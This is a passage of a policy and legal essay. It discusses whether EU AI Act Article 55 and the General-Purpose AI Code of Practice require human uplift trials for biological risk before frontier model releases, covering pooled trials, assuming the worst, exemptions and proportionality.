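The METR essay proposes large trials about twice a year, independent of the release schedule, with benchmarks as the test before each release. AI companies could pay for the trials jointly, or government institutes could run them.

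Sharing a trial would remove most of the delay and spread the cost. If five developers each tested their own model in a separate trial with 76 people per arm, they would need 760 participants in total. One trial with five AI arms and a shared control arm would need only 456. If the cost rose in proportion to the number of participants, each developer would pay about $1.1 million instead of $1.9 million. Recital (e) of the Code encourages this kind of cooperation by mentioning the advantages of sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure.

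The separate arms matter legally because Article 55 requires each provider to evaluate its own model. Hong and colleagues let participants use three companies' models side by side, so their result provides little evidence about any one company's model. A developer could still use a combined result as background, but would probably need other evidence to connect it to the model it was releasing.

Two trials a year would fit the Code's reporting schedule, since signatories must update their reports on their most capable models at least every six months, with exceptions such as a model whose abilities haven't changed. Each update could cover the latest trial.

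The drawback is that people would be using a new model before anyone had tested it in a trial. Active Site finished its laboratory work in August 2025 and published the results in February 2026. If later trials took as long, results for a model released midway between two trials would come about 11 months after its release, after three months of waiting for the next trial, two months of laboratory work and six months of analysis and writing. Developers that took part would presumably learn the results sooner.

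This may be tolerable for a model that stays on the company's own servers, because the company can tighten its filters or withdraw the model if the trial finds a large uplift. The METR essay accepts a higher risk for a few months if misuse is unlikely, but not if the stakes are too high or the wait for the next trial is too long.

The proposal fails for open-weight models, which anyone can download, because the developer can't tighten their safeguards or withdraw them after release. A developer that wants evidence from a trial about an open-weight model has to get it before release and accept the delay.

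### Assuming that the model is dangerous

A developer can also assume, without measuring uplift, that its model would help an attacker, and protect it accordingly. Anthropic did something close to this in May 2025, when it released Claude Opus 4 under stricter safeguards without having established that the model had crossed the threshold for them. It did still test for uplift, and its small trial was part of the uncertain evidence behind that decision. In July 2025, OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology, although it had no definitive evidence that the agent could help a novice cause severe harm.

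The best argument against requiring a trial before every release is that the result can't change a developer's choice of safeguards if the developer will apply its strictest ones anyway. It is then hard to call the trial necessary for that choice, and the money might do more good if the developer spent it on better safeguards.

Safeguards don't remove the duty to evaluate, because Article 55 lists evaluation and mitigation separately. But once they are in place, the developer most needs to find out how well they work. Appendix 3.3 of the Code requires signatories to test this, including when people actively try to get around the safeguards. Adversarial testing is the natural method. A trial with the safeguards left on could also show how many ordinary users get past them.

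Safeguards that filter out dangerous questions also block some legitimate ones, which can frustrate biologists and slow useful research. Building the filters takes months, so the METR essay advises developers to start before a trial shows that the filters are needed. Early use also gives developers time to reduce the number of harmless questions the filters block.

A developer also can't assume the worst at every level of risk, because at the highest one the right response may be not to release the model. Measure 4.1 requires signatories to define at least one level that their model hasn't reached, so a developer that assumes its model can help novices must still show that the model falls short of some higher level, such as substantially helping a trained team to develop a new weapon. It then has to ask how much the model helps experts, whom no published laboratory trial seems to have tested.

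A developer that assumes its open-weight model is dangerous has no easy way to proceed, because users can remove the safeguards. If it takes the assumption seriously, it should keep the weights private.

### Exemptions in the Code

The Code contains several provisions that a signatory might use to avoid a trial. Under Recital (a), appropriate measures will often mean at least the state of the art, unless a less advanced method can "conclusively" rule out the risk. This exemption helps developers of weak models, for which a benchmark can rule out the risk, but it is much harder to use for a model that scores well. A small trial that finds no significant difference wouldn't conclusively rule out the risk either.

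Appendix 2 covers models that are "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. The earlier model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025, or have completed the full assessment with an acceptable result. The signatory must know the earlier model well and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher on relevant light-weight benchmarks, apart from negligible differences, and must not create materially different risks.

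This status has fairly narrow stated benefits, freeing a signatory from using outside evaluators, from six-monthly updates and from publishing summaries of its assessment. It does not expressly exempt the signatory from its own evaluations under Measure 3.2, and the benchmark comparison must also follow that measure. Still, it would be hard to justify a new trial for a cheaper, slightly weaker version of a model that had already had one. A new flagship model normally won't qualify for the status, because it scores higher than its predecessors.

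The rule against duplicating assessments is more useful for developers that have already run a trial. A developer that found a large uplift and responded with strong safeguards could rely on that finding for the next model and concentrate on whether the safeguards still work. If the trial found little uplift, the developer would need new evidence for a more capable successor.

Recital (f) supports alternative methods that achieve equal or better safety more efficiently. A developer could cite it to justify replacing a trial with strong safeguards, or with a new automated test that predicts how people perform in the laboratory. But the developer has to show that the alternative is at least as safe. For an automated test, the developer would need trial results to check the predictions against, so somebody would have to run at least a few trials first.

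Recital (h) gives small companies some relief by calling for simplified compliance where proportionate, such as an exemption from some reporting. Small companies may also ask the AI Office for support or resources for outside evaluations. Paying for a trial is a real burden for them. A company with $50 million in yearly revenue would spend about two weeks' revenue on one like Active Site's. Mougan and colleagues also measure burden against a provider's size and capacity.

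But a small company's model can do as much damage as a large company's. If a small developer has trained a model that may help people make biological weapons, a desk-based trial, a place in a pooled trial or help from the AI Office would be better than no trial.

### Precaution and graver harms

Recital (g) of the Code stresses the precautionary principle, especially where scientific data don't yet allow a complete assessment. Uplift is a good example, because there have been few trials, their groups are small, and models change faster than researchers can test them. The principle makes it harder for a developer to argue that a model is safe because nobody has shown it to be dangerous. It doesn't necessarily favour trials, though, because a developer can also take precautions by adding safeguards before the evidence is complete.

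Mougan and colleagues treat precaution as a reason to keep evaluating until evaluators are confident enough in their risk estimate, and they give it considerable weight in the balancing step. Under their approach, a developer that stops after an inconclusive benchmark needs a better reason than the cost of the next test.

In the Kalkar case, the German Federal Constitutional Court ruled that graver accidents must be less probable. It gave no formula, but one simple version of the rule keeps the expected loss constant. If society accepted a 1 in 1,000 chance of a $1 billion harm, it would accept only a 1 in 100,000 chance of a $100 billion harm. The Kalkar decision doesn't govern Article 55, but a similar argument is available under EU law because Article 56(2)(d) also provides for measures that take severity and probability into account.

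This argument supports strict precautions more clearly than it supports trials. If 77 novices used a model and none completed the dangerous sequence of tasks, the true success rate for such people could still be nearly 4 per cent. No trial of realistic size could show directly that a catastrophe has a probability of 1 in 100,000. A trial can reveal a large uplift, or improve one part of a wider estimate that also covers how many people would try and whether they could get the materials.

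Proportionality would therefore probably excuse a developer from running a laboratory trial before each release if the developer keeps the model on its own servers, applies strong safeguards and tests them thoroughly. The delay would be expensive, and the result might not change what the developer does. The excuse is much weaker if the developer leaves out such safeguards because it believes the model gives novices little help. A desk-based trial could test that belief within weeks, for a small fraction of what the company earns.

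A developer that publishes the weights of a highly capable model has the weakest excuse for skipping a trial. The trial delays release once, by eight weeks, but the risk from releasing the model lasts as long as people keep copies of it and it remains more helpful than the alternatives.
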